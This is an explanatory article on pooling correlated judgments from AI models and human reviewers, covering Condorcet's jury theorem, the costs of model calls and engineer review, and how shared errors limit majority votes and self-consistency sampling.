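# Combining correlated and costly judgments from AI systems and human reviewers

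## Why pool judgments, and what each one costs

Pooling judgments means asking more than one person or machine the same question and combining their answers into one. Juries work this way, and so do ensembles in machine learning, which are groups of models that vote. Language models have made extra opinions easy to buy, because a user can put one question to several models, or to the same model many times. How much the extra opinions help depends on whether the sources make different mistakes, and whether they are worth having also depends on their price.

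When an AI coding agent writes a change to a program, a team must accept or reject it. The team can ask several models, several of its engineers, or some of each. Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) set up a test of this kind in *When Policies Change Probabilities*. For each of 360 reported issues in Python projects, they kept one AI-written patch that passed a stored set of automated tests and one that failed it, 720 patches in all. Four models, from DeepSeek, xAI, Mistral and OpenAI, estimated each patch's chance of failing and, for many of the patches, also chose whether to accept or reject it.

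Each patch here is an *item*, a question to decide. A *source* is whatever answers it, whether a model, a particular prompt given to a particular model, or a person. An *input* is one answer from one source on one item. Three models and two engineers who each look at a patch supply five inputs, and so does one model that answers five times.

A source's *accuracy*, written p, is the share of items it judges correctly. An engineer who judges 100 patches and agrees with the tests on 70 of them has an accuracy of 0.7. Accuracy depends on the mix of items. Kudum and colleagues built a set in which half the patches fail, so a reviewer who rejected every patch would score 0.5. If only one patch in ten failed, the same reviewer would score 0.1. Accuracy also depends on how correctness is defined, since a patch can pass its tests and still be insecure.

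Under a *majority vote*, the team accepts the patch if more than half of the inputs favour accepting it. In a *weighted vote*, some inputs count more than others. If an engineer's vote counts three and two models' votes count one each, the engineer decides every time.

The last term, *error correlation* (ρ), measures how much two reviewers' mistakes overlap by comparing their right-or-wrong records across items. It is 0 when their errors are unrelated and 1 when they fail on exactly the same items. Suppose two reviewers are each right on 70 patches in 100. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 9 patches (0.3 × 0.3). If both are in fact wrong on 20, ρ is (0.20 − 0.09) / (0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.52.

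### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet published the classic argument for pooling judgments in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* sets out its assumptions in modern form. There are two options, and one of them is correct regardless of what the group decides. Every voter has the same accuracy, which is above one half. The votes are also independent, so learning that one voter erred doesn't change the probability that the others did. Under these conditions, the probability that the majority is right rises as the group grows from one odd size to the next, and it approaches certainty as the group grows without limit.

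For an odd number n of votes, that chance is a sum over all the ways in which more than half of them can be right:

P(n, p) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick which k of the n voters are right. With three reviewers at p = 0.7, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.784. With five reviewers, this rises to 0.837, and with eleven, to 0.922.

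| Accuracy of each vote | 1 vote | 3 votes | 5 votes | 11 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.300 | 0.216 | 0.163 | 0.078 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.648 | 0.683 | 0.753 |
| 0.7 | 0.700 | 0.784 | 0.837 | 0.922 |
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.972 | 0.991 | over 0.999 |

It helps to see why the numbers move. Add two votes to an odd group, and the verdict can change in only two situations. Either the correct side was one vote short and both newcomers are right, or it was ahead by one and both newcomers are wrong. If the group had 2m + 1 votes before, the net gain works out as

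C(2m + 1, m) × [p(1 − p)]ᵐ⁺¹ × (2p − 1)

At p = 0.7, the first extra pair of votes adds 8.4 percentage points to the majority's accuracy and the second adds 5.3. Each later pair adds less, and going from five votes to eleven adds 8.5 points in total. Adding one vote to an odd-sized group doesn't improve accuracy if a coin flip settles ties. This is why *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives 0.938 for a panel of fourteen at p = 0.7, the same as for thirteen.

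Large panels are rarely unanimous, even when every assumption holds. With twenty independent advisers at p = 0.9, the majority is almost certain to be right, but at least two advisers will be on each side about 61% of the time. A split panel is therefore no sign that pooling has failed, though a narrow margin does make the majority less likely to be right. In the fourteen-vote panel, an 8–6 result lowers that probability from 0.938 to 0.845.

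The sign of the gain depends on the last factor, 2p − 1. When p is below one half, this factor is negative, and every added pair of reviewers makes the majority less likely to be correct. At p = 0.3, three reviewers reach a correct majority 21.6% of the time and eleven reach one 7.8% of the time. Each figure is 100% minus the corresponding figure for p = 0.7. This matters for any system that sends disputed verdicts to a larger panel. *Accord* (2026), a proposal for settling disputes on the Solana blockchain, handles appeals this way and warns that larger panels amplify error when jurors do worse than chance.

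Even a reviewer that is good overall can be wrong more often than right on a particular kind of item. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of trials in which witnesses seem honest but lie. The equivalent in code review might be a patch that looks tidy but breaks something in a file none of the reviewers opened.

Whether an equal-weight majority vote helps also depends on how similar the voters are in accuracy. If an engineer with accuracy 0.9 votes with two models at 0.6 each, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 79% of the time, so the team would do better to ask the engineer alone.

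Independence is the hardest condition to meet, and shared errors can remove most of the gain from pooling. In *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), three classifiers built on one model sorted speakers at city council meetings with accuracies of 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2%. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been about 94% accurate, but the actual figure was 87.7%.

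### What an input costs

Companies charge for model answers by the token, a fragment of a word, and charge more for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists that model at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page listed rates of $10 and $50 in September 2026. OpenAI sells GPT-6 Sol for $2 and $10, a fifth of Astra's prices.

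If a verdict on a patch takes 20,000 tokens of code and context and 2,000 tokens of reasoning and answer, it costs about 24 cents from Fable 5.2, 30 cents from Astra and 6 cents from Sol. Repeat verdicts from the same model can cost less. Anthropic charges only $0.20 per million tokens for text that the system has recently read and stored, so a second verdict from Fable 5.2 on the same patch would cost about 8 cents. The cheapest extra vote therefore often comes from a model that has already voted, but that vote is also the most likely to repeat an earlier mistake.

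A thorough review costs far more than a single call. In Anthropic's *Code Review* service, several AI agents read a change in the context of the whole codebase and then check one another's findings. A review averages $15 to $25, roughly 60 to 100 times the price of the single verdict above. The service lists suspected bugs but doesn't approve or block the change.

The cost of a judgment also varies from item to item. Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026), in *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, ran four reviewing agents and one fixing agent over 465 AI-written changes, once with each of three models. Token use depended most on the size of the change. A change with twice as many changed lines used an estimated 25% to 51% more tokens, depending on the model. At equal size, a change to typical healthy code used 22% to 35% fewer tokens than one to typical unhealthy,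 or messy, code. A budget that assumes a flat price per vote will be too low for large changes.

Combining judgments can add to the cost. Counting accept-or-reject verdicts is free, but written reviews need merging, which in *SWR-Bench* (2025) took one more model call after the n independent reviews.

The second kind of cost is delay. Anthropic's reviews take 20 minutes on average. A team that requests all its inputs at once waits only for the slowest. If it requests them one after another, the waits add up, but it can stop as soon as it has enough information. A team can also pay to wait less, since Fable 5.2 has a fast mode that runs up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price.

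An engineer's review has no list price, so it is natural to measure it in time. If an engineer costs an employer, say, $120 an hour, a fifteen-minute review costs $30, and Anthropic's $15 to $25 would buy between 7 and 13 minutes. These dollar figures understate the problem because a team can't add reviewers the same day. Anthropic reports in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* that code output per engineer grew 200% in a year and that review became a bottleneck, with reviewers only skimming many changes. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues cite a firm where automated review overtook human review, yet the load on each remaining human reviewer roughly doubled.

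How many of the votes in the table above are worth buying depends on these prices. Moving from three votes to five at p = 0.7 prevents about 5.3 wrong decisions per hundred patches, if errors are independent. With model verdicts at 24 cents each, the two extra votes are worth buying if a wrong decision costs more than about $9. With engineer verdicts at $30 each, a wrong decision would have to cost more than about $1,130.

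The remaining cost is that of *labelled* items, ones whose correct answer is already known. A team needs them before the first real vote, to check whether a source is right more than half the time or to decide how much weight it deserves. Kudum and colleagues set aside 160 of their 360 issues (320 of the 720 patches) for this. They used some of these patches to choose the cutoff at which a second model's risk score became a warning, and others to measure how reliable that warning was.

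Estimating a source's accuracy to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes roughly 320 labelled items if the accuracy is near 0.7. Estimating it to within 2 points takes about 2,000. Related items provide less information than unrelated ones, so more of them are needed. Automated tests can label items with little effort, but when only a careful expert can determine the right answer, each label also takes expert time. The estimate applies only to one version of one source on one kind of item, so a new model requires repeating at least part of the measurement.

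### What the judgments are for

The number of judgments to buy depends on what the buyer wants to know. If the aim is to decide one item, such as whether to merge a patch, all the judgments have to go to that item. If the judgments are independent and each has a 70% chance of being correct, a majority vote needs fifteen of them to reach 95% accuracy and thirty-one to reach 99%.

A manager who wants to know what share of AI-written patches fail has a different problem, because no single verdict matters much. Suppose 10% of the patches fail, and reviewers are right 70% of the time on good and bad patches alike. They will flag 34% of the patches: 7% correctly and 27% by mistake. Reviewing more patches will not remove this bias, but the manager can correct for it if the reviewers' accuracy is known. The correction is to subtract the false-alarm rate of 0.3 from the flagged share, then divide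 by 0.4, the difference between the rates at which reviewers flag bad patches (0.7) and good ones (0.3).

After that correction, only chance variation remains, and it shrinks fastest when the judgments cover many patches. Judging 1,000 patches once each gives a standard error, the typical size of the chance error, of about 3.7 percentage points. Using the same 1,000 judgments to judge 200 patches five times each, with a majority vote on each patch, gives about 4.4. So one judgment per patch is better here, as long as there are enough patches for all the judgments.

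Sometimes the question has no correct answer. Whether a function is pleasant to read may be a matter of taste, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there may be no fact that makes some judgments of taste correct. Condorcet's theorem doesn't apply in such cases. A team can still learn how opinion divides, perhaps with 60% of its engineers liking the function and 40% not, but it loses that information if it keeps only the majority verdict.

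Measuring such a split requires many people to judge the same item. If seven of eleven randomly chosen engineers approve, the share in the whole profession could plausibly be from 35% to 85%, and narrowing the margin to 10 points either way takes about a hundred engineers. A hundred answers from one model cost much less, but they would measure how that model's answers vary, which may not resemble how engineers differ.

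## How shared errors limit a majority

Shared errors eliminated most of the potential gain from voting among the three council-meeting classifiers. The loss in any vote depends on how strongly the errors correlate and which items the shared errors affect.

### The effective number of votes

Score a vote as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose that n reviewers all have accuracy p and that every pair has error correlation ρ. A single vote then has variance p(1 − p), and any two votes have covariance ρp(1 − p). The variance of the total is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average, which is the share of reviewers who are right:

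Var(share right) = p(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

With independent votes, the variance would be p(1 − p)/n. So n correlated votes give an average that is only as steady as the average of a smaller number of independent ones. That smaller number is the *effective number of votes*:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, it approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it.

| Votes | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.4 |
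|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 11 | 7.3 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| 101 | 16.8 | 9.2 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| Ceiling | 20 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |

At ρ = 0.4, going from 5 votes to 101 adds about half an effective vote. The two patch reviewers in the earlier example, with ρ = 0.52, together count as 1.3 effective votes, and with a hundred more like them the total would still be below 2.

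Survey sampling has the same problem. Neighbours tend to give similar answers, so twenty interviews on one street yield less information than twenty across a city. Leslie Kish, in his 1965 textbook *Survey Sampling*, called the factor 1 + (n − 1)ρ the design effect. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied experts estimating a quantity with jointly normal errors. They found that a set of dependent experts is equivalent to a smaller set of independent ones, and that the value of each additional expert can fall very quickly.

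Variance is most of what matters when averaging numerical estimates, but the result of a majority vote depends only on whether an answer's share of the votes is above or below one half.

### Where the correlation comes from

Reviewers who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes, because some items are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, analyzed this effect in *N-version programming*, in which several programmers write the same program separately and the versions vote on each output. They defined θ for each input as the share of all possible programmers whose version would fail on it. Later researchers call θ the difficulty of the input. In code review, θ would be the share of reviewers who would misjudge a given patch.

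Pick two reviewers at random and show them one patch. Both are wrong with probability θ × θ. Over all patches, this averages to

P(both wrong) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

If errors were independent across patches, the result would be E[θ]². The excess over E[θ]² is the variance of the difficulty, and dividing that variance by p(1 − p) gives the error correlation ρ.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition, each coin shows tails with probability 0.4, and under another, with probability 0.6. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin shows tails half the time, so if the coins were independent, both would show tails with probability 0.25. The actual probability is 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, even though neither coin affects the other.

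The two reviewers are independent given the patch but correlated across patches. Once a patch's difficulty is known, one reviewer's mistake doesn't help predict the other's. When it isn't known, a mistake by one is evidence that the patch is hard, which makes a mistake by the other more likely. Secret ballots and separate offices secure only independence given the item. Eckhardt and Lee proved that independence across items requires θ to be the same for practically every item, which they thought unlikely in most applications.

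Even a very small correlation between errors can matter when failures are rare. In one example, no version fails on about 99% of inputs, and on the rest the probability that a version fails ranges from 1% to 10%, depending on the input. A single version fails about twice in 10,000 runs. The error correlation is only 0.03, so five versions are still worth about 4.5 effective votes. Yet a majority of the five fails about once in 440,000 runs, compared with about once in 12 billion if their errors were independent. With the correlation, getting below one failure in a billion takes seventeen versions instead of five.

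### Testing independence with 27 programs

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the independence assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each version first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set would have removed common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on a million more cases and compared their outputs with those of a trusted reference program.

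The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 127 expected if they had failed independently. That excess is about a hundred standard errors, far too large to be due to chance. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared faults were misunderstandings. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is sound in pure mathematics but fails in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. Others tested whether three points lie on a line but forgot one of the two ways this can happen. Knight and Leveson blamed neither fault on the specification.

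The later paper *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* adds that many joint failures came from faults in seemingly unrelated parts of the programs. Versions could fail together without sharing a bug if the same input exposed a bug in each. This fits the difficulty model well. It also means that checking whether two sources' errors are independent requires records of when each was right or wrong, because comparing their explanations for a mistake can't show it.

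The reply also shows that voting still helped. Groups of three versions failed on average on 0.004% of cases, about one-seventeenth of the single-version rate. If the programs had failed independently, the group rate calculated from their individual rates would have been about 0.0001%. The actual rate was some 35 times as high.

Critics, chiefly Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and his former students, objected that a more disciplined development process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson pointed to a NASA study of 20 programs, written by a method close to the one the critics favoured, which also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. They cautioned that their own result covered only one application and programs of at most about a thousand lines, and they did not conclude that N-version programming fails.

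Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the exercise with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, giving the original specification to coding agents from five vendors. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software-engineering blog The Shape of Code, compares the results with those of 1986. The agents wrote 23 programs in each of three languages. They had no chance to repair programs that failed the acceptance test, and 21 of the 69 failed.

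| Programs | Joint failures expected if independent | Joint failures observed |
|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal (1986) | 127 | 1,255 |
| AI agents, Pascal (2026) | 6 | 426 |
| AI agents, Python (2026) | 57 | 424 |
| AI agents, Rust (2026) | 6 | 424 |

Each count is out of a million inputs. The totals are nearly identical in three languages, as would be expected if the same difficult inputs caused programs to fail in any language, though the totals alone don't prove this. As with the students' programs, groups of the agents' programs were more reliable on average than single programs.

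### Three correlated votes

How much accuracy does a majority lose at a given correlation? Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, a study of stock picks by three language models, gives a formula for three voters. Let π be the probability that a reviewer judges a particular item correctly, so π = 1 − θ. Suppose that π varies over items according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with parameters

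a = p(1 − ρ)/ρ and b = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ

These values make the average accuracy p and the error correlation ρ. On an item with a given π, at least two of three reviewers are right with probability 3π² − 2π³. Averaging over items gives the majority's accuracy:

M = 3E[π²] − 2E[π³] = p(p + ρ(1 − p))(3 − 2p + ρ(2p − 1)) / (1 + ρ)

If p = 0.7 and ρ = 0.4, then a = 1.05 and b = 0.45. The mean of π² is 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.574, and the mean of π³ is 0.574 × (a + 2)/(a + b + 2), or 0.500. The majority is therefore right with probability 1.722 − 1.000 = 0.722. One reviewer would be right with probability 0.7 and a majority of three independent reviewers with probability 0.784, so the correlated majority achieves about a quarter of the gain that independent reviewers would.

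Most of the loss in accuracy occurs at low correlations. At ρ = 0.2, the majority's accuracy is 0.745, and nearly half the gain is already lost. Raising ρ from 0.8 to 1 lowers accuracy by only another 0.2 percentage points. The 87.7% that the council-meeting classifiers reached corresponds to a ρ of about 0.4 in this formula.

The Beta curve is only a convenient choice, however, and a different curve can give a different answer. As Zhang notes, the accuracy of a three-way vote depends on how often all three voters are right together, as well as on p and ρ. With p = 0.7 and ρ = 0.4, the probability that all three are right can be anywhere from 0.448 to 0.574. The majority's accuracy is 1.722 minus twice this probability, so it can range from 57.4% to 82.6%.

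At the top of this range, reviewers err either alone or all together, and a lone error never makes the majority wrong. This panel does better than three independent reviewers would. At the bottom, errors come mostly in pairs, which is the worst arrangement for a panel of three, and a single reviewer would do better than the panel. If reviewers are independent given the item, as in the difficulty model, the range narrows to between 68.0% and 78.1%. The effective number of votes is 1.67 in all these cases.

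The effective number does support a guarantee, though a weak one. Krishna Ladha proved in 1992 a lower bound on the majority's accuracy that uses only the average accuracy and the pairwise correlations. When all reviewers have the same p (above one half) and all pairs the same ρ, it becomes

P(majority right) ≥ (p − ½)² / ((p − ½)² + p(1 − p)/n_eff)

When each reviewer is right 70% of the time (p = 0.7), the bound guarantees that a majority will be 95% accurate only with about 100 effective votes, although fifteen independent votes are enough in practice. When the correlation between reviewers' errors is 0.4 (ρ = 0.4), the effective number of votes cannot exceed 2.5, however many reviewers are added. The bound then guarantees at most 32% accuracy, well below the 70% that one reviewer achieves alone.

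In *More, better or different?*, Arrhenius and Markström (2024) give an extreme example of how much the pattern of errors can matter. On every item, exactly the smallest possible majority is right, such as 51 of 101 voters, and its members are chosen at random. Each voter is right only slightly more than half the time, but the majority is always right. Ladha's bound is 1 in this case because the number of right votes has zero variance. Arrhenius and Markström mistakenly present it as a case in which the bound falls to 0 as the jury grows.

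A small change to their jury does show that judging a jury by its effective number can badly underrate it. In the changed version, all 101 voters are right on half the items and exactly 51 are right on the other half. The majority still never errs. But the votes now have a correlation of about 0.32 and an effective number of about 3, so the bound guarantees a majority accuracy of only about 51%.

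### When a larger panel keeps improving

What happens as the panel grows depends on the items that most reviewers get wrong. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, states the condition exactly. Let S stand for everything about an item that affects all the reviewers, such as its difficulty or a misleading comment in the code, and let p(S) be a reviewer's accuracy once S is fixed. Given S, the votes are independent, so Condorcet's theorem applies to each kind of item separately. Where p(S) is above one half, a large enough majority is almost surely right. Where it is below one half, a large enough majority is almost surely wrong. If p(S) is never exactly one half, the error rate of an unlimited panel is therefore

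limiting error = P(p(S) < ½)

If the shared factor never pushes reviewers' accuracy below one half, the majority still converges to the truth as reviewers are added, and correlation only slows this down. If it sometimes does, the majority's error rate has a floor that adding reviewers cannot lower.

Two software projects with 90 patches each show the difference. In project A, reviewers have an accuracy of 0.75 on 80 patches and 0.3 on the other 10. In project B, their accuracy is 0.9 on 30 patches and 0.6 on the other 60. Both projects have an average accuracy of 0.7 and the same error correlation, about 0.095.

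| Votes per patch | Majority accuracy, project A | Majority accuracy, project B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 77.4% | 75.6% |
| 11 | 86.7% | 83.6% |
| 101 | 88.9% | 98.6% |
| No limit | 88.9% | 100% |

Small panels do better in project A, and large panels do better in project B. A team that measured only accuracy and pairwise correlation could not tell which project it had. A trial with three reviewers per patch would not reveal project A's weakness with large panels either, because project A looks safer than project B when there are only three reviewers.

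Enlarging a panel can even make its majority less accurate. In another of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a panel of seven versions fails less often than a panel of any other size. Each extra pair of votes helps on items where accuracy is above one half and hurts on items where it is below. Both effects shrink as the panel grows, but the benefit can shrink first, when the majority already gets nearly all the easy items right and its accuracy on the misleading ones is still falling.

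Dietrich and Spiekermann found a condition that rules this out and describe it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. For any margin, items on which accuracy exceeds one half by that margin must be at least as common as items on which it falls short by the same margin. For example, an accuracy of 0.7 must occur at least as often as 0.3. If votes are also independent given the shared facts, the majority's accuracy never falls as the group grows from one odd size to the next. It approaches the probability that the facts favour the truth, plus half the probability that they favour neither side.

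Their entry also explains why the more optimistic versions of Condorcet's theorem are hard to apply. Independence is believable only if we hold fixed everything the reviewers share, including the evidence and their training. But some of those fixed situations will be misleading, such as a patch with a convincing but false test report, and in those the reviewers are no longer right more often than wrong. If we hold less fixed, the reviewers are again right more often than wrong, but their judgments are no longer independent.

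The shared factor can also be a person. In the opinion-leader model, each voter copies a leader with some probability and otherwise votes independently. Suppose the leader and the voters' own judgments are each right with probability 0.7. When the leader is wrong, a voter who copies 20% of the time is still right with probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, so a large group outvotes the leader. A voter who copies 40% of the time is right with probability only 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, so a large group repeats the leader's errors. As the group grows, its error rate approaches 30%, the same as a single voter's, even though the correlation between voters' errors is only 0.16.

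The threshold here is a copying probability of 28.6%, which agrees with the general limit in Karge (2025), *When Diversity in Voting Trumps Ability*. That limit also covers votes among many options. If voters deciding independently favour the correct option over any rival by a margin Δ, a large group is sure to find it as long as the probability of copying stays below Δ/(1 + Δ). With two options and an accuracy of 0.7, the margin is 0.4 and the limit is 0.4/1.4, or 28.6%.

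### The Gaussian error floor

To put a number on the floor, one has to say how the shared factor varies. A common choice, which Aksu also uses, gives each reviewer a hidden score on every item:

scoreⱼ = √r × S + √(1 − r) × εⱼ

Here S is common to all reviewers and εⱼ is specific to reviewer j. S and the εⱼ are independent and follow the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 1. The score can represent how confusing the item looks to that reviewer, and r, the *latent correlation*, is the correlation between two reviewers' scores. A reviewer is right when the score is at most Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, so each reviewer is right with probability p.

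Now fix S. Reviewer j is right when εⱼ is small enough, which gives

p(S) = Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) − √r × S) / √(1 − r))

This falls below one half when S exceeds Φ⁻¹(p)/√r. The probability of such an S is the error floor:

floor = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √r)

For p = 0.8 and r = 0.5, Φ⁻¹(0.8) is 0.842 and √r is 0.707. Their ratio is 1.19, and Φ(−1.19) is 0.117, so the majority of a panel of unlimited size errs on about 12% of items, compared with 20% for one reviewer. A majority of three independent reviewers with the same accuracy would err on 10.4%.

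| Accuracy of each vote | r = 0.1 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4.9% | 14.7% | 22.9% | 27.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.4% | 4.6% | 11.7% | 16.6% |
| 0.9 | under 0.01% | 0.5% | 3.5% | 6.9% |

The latent correlation r differs from the error correlation ρ, which a team would compute from right-or-wrong records. At p = 0.8, an r of 0.5 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.29. Aksu uses the same symbol for both, so they are easy to confuse. A team that measured ρ = 0.29 and used it as r in the floor formula would get a floor of 6%, about half the true figure.

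A more serious caution is that the formula yields a floor whenever r is above zero, because it assumes a bell curve. The curve has no upper end, so some items are always confusing enough to push accuracy below one half. Correlated errors don't always produce a floor, and in Project B they didn't. To find out whether a real panel has one, a team needs labelled items on which many reviewers have voted, so that it can count the items that most of them got wrong.

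### Jury theorems for dependent votes

Political theorists studied dependent voters for decades before language models, mostly to learn whether large electorates can be trusted. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) reviews this work. Berg (1993) and Ladha (1995) modelled opinions that spread from voter to voter as draws from an urn. In a Pólya urn, each voter draws a ball, votes by its colour and puts it back with another of the same colour, so early votes sway later ones. Groups of such voters are more reliable than individuals but do not approach certainty. In a hypergeometric urn, nobody puts the ball back, so each right vote makes the next one slightly less likely to be right, and large groups do converge on the truth.

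The Pólya urn, in which voters influence each other, produces the same pattern of votes as the Beta mixture, in which they only face the same hard items. Vote records alone therefore can't be used to distinguish influence from shared difficulty. At p = 0.7 and ρ = 0.4, the majority of an unlimited panel is right about 74.6% of the time under either model, only slightly more often than the 72.2% for a panel of three.

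Pivato's theorem covers many voting rules, including plurality votes among several options. Under these rules, a large group finds the correct answer if its members are competent enough on average and the average covariance between them shrinks towards zero as the group grows. Strong correlation within small clusters does no harm as long as new members keep coming from outside them. The covariance condition can hold in a social network where people have few enough connections, or in a deliberating group where no member has too much influence. Ladha had proved the two-option case in 1992.

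A fixed correlation between every pair of voters can't meet that condition, because the average covariance stays the same however many voters join. The same happens when all the voters draw on a few sources of information. Dietrich and List showed in 2004 that even a very large group of such voters can't be more reliable than its sources. If every reviewer of a patch relies on the same incomplete test log, a thousand reviewers will miss what the log leaves out.

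## Asking one model many times

Answers from one model have more in common than a test log, because they come from the same training and usually the same prompt. They still differ because a language model picks each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable token, and at higher temperatures it sometimes picks less probable ones.

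In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), Wang, Wei and colleagues used this variation in a voting method. They prompted a model to reason in steps, sampled 40 solutions to each question and took the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning. They called this *self-consistency*. It raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%, compared with a single answer generated by choosing the most probable token at each step. The winning answer needs only a *plurality*, meaning more votes than any other answer, which can be well under half.

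Self-consistency is still a standard way to use extra computing on a question. Later studies have shown that the right answer often appears among the samples but loses the vote, and that on some questions extra samples make the result worse.

### Coverage and selection

*Coverage* is the share of items on which at least one sample is right. *Selection* is the step of choosing one answer to return, and its accuracy is the share of items on which that answer is right. If each sample on an item is right with probability π, then n independent samples include a right one with probability

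1 − (1 − π)ⁿ

When π is 0.01, this is 63% for 100 samples and 99.3% for 500. But only about five of the 500 answers would be right, so the right answer will rarely win a vote.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew 10,000 solutions from Llama-3-8B-Instruct for each of 128 competition problems from the MATH dataset. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct solution, rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000. To choose which answer to return, they tried voting and a reward model, a second model trained to score answers. The method that improved most over the same range went from 40.50% to 41.41% accuracy.

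In *From Discovery to Decision*, Li and Li (2026) tested several small models with 16 samples per question. In 81% to 98% of the cases where the right answer appeared but lost the vote, depending on the test, it first appeared early enough that it could still have won. It lost because a wrong answer kept getting votes.

### Why the vote settles on the modal answer

For a given item and prompt, a model gives each possible answer with a fixed probability. The most probable answer is the *modal answer*. Suppose it has probability 0.6 and the only other answer has 0.4. After 100 samples, the modal answer's expected lead is 20 votes, and chance typically shifts the lead by about 10. After 10,000 samples, the expected lead is 2,000 votes and the typical shift is about 98. The expected lead grows in proportion to the number of samples, but the typical shift grows only with the square root of that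 number, so with enough samples the modal answer almost always gets the most votes.

Taking more samples moves accuracy on an item towards 100% if the answer the model gives most often is right, and towards zero if it is wrong. The first two rows of this table differ only in which of the two answers is correct.

| Samples | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item with π = 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.648 | 0.683 | 0.710 | 0.733 | 1 |
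| Item with π = 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.352 | 0.317 | 0.290 | 0.267 | 0 |
| Item with π = 0.8 | 0.800 | 0.896 | 0.942 | 0.967 | 0.980 | 1 |
| Half 0.6, half 0.4 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.5 |
| Half 0.8, half 0.4 | 0.600 | 0.624 | 0.630 | 0.628 | 0.623 | 0.5 |

In an equal mix of 0.6 and 0.4 items, the gains and losses from taking more samples cancel exactly. With unequal shares, accuracy rises steadily if the 0.6 items are more common and falls steadily if the 0.4 items are. If the easier items in the equal mix have a rate of 0.8 instead, accuracy rises and then falls, as in Eckhardt and Lee's example of a panel that works best with seven versions. Going from one sample to three raises accuracy by 9.6 points on the 0.8 items and lowers it by 4.8 points on the 0.4 items. Going from five to seven raises it by 2.5 points and lowers it by 2.8, so five samples is the best number for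 this mix.

Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, worked out the general case for two possible answers. Let a share α of the items have a rate p₁ above one half, and let the rest have a rate p₂ below it. When accuracy rises and then falls, the best number of samples is about

2 × ln[α(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2p₂))] / ln[p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁))]

For the mix in the last row this is 5.4, which agrees with the table. With rates of 0.8 and 0.4, accuracy rises at first only if more than a third of the items are easier ones. The printed theorem reverses this inequality. Chen and colleagues also saw accuracy rise and then fall in practice as they added samples to a vote among GPT-3.5's answers to high-school physics questions.

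When a question has more than two possible answers, the accuracy of a vote also depends on how the wrong answers are spread. In an example from Li and Li, each of 16 samples is right with probability 0.3, wrong with probability 0.6 and blank otherwise. If all the wrong samples give the same answer, the vote is right 7.4% of the time. If they scatter evenly over 32 different answers, it is right 88.7% of the time. Each sample is just as likely to be right in both cases, but in the second, no single wrong answer is likely to get many votes.

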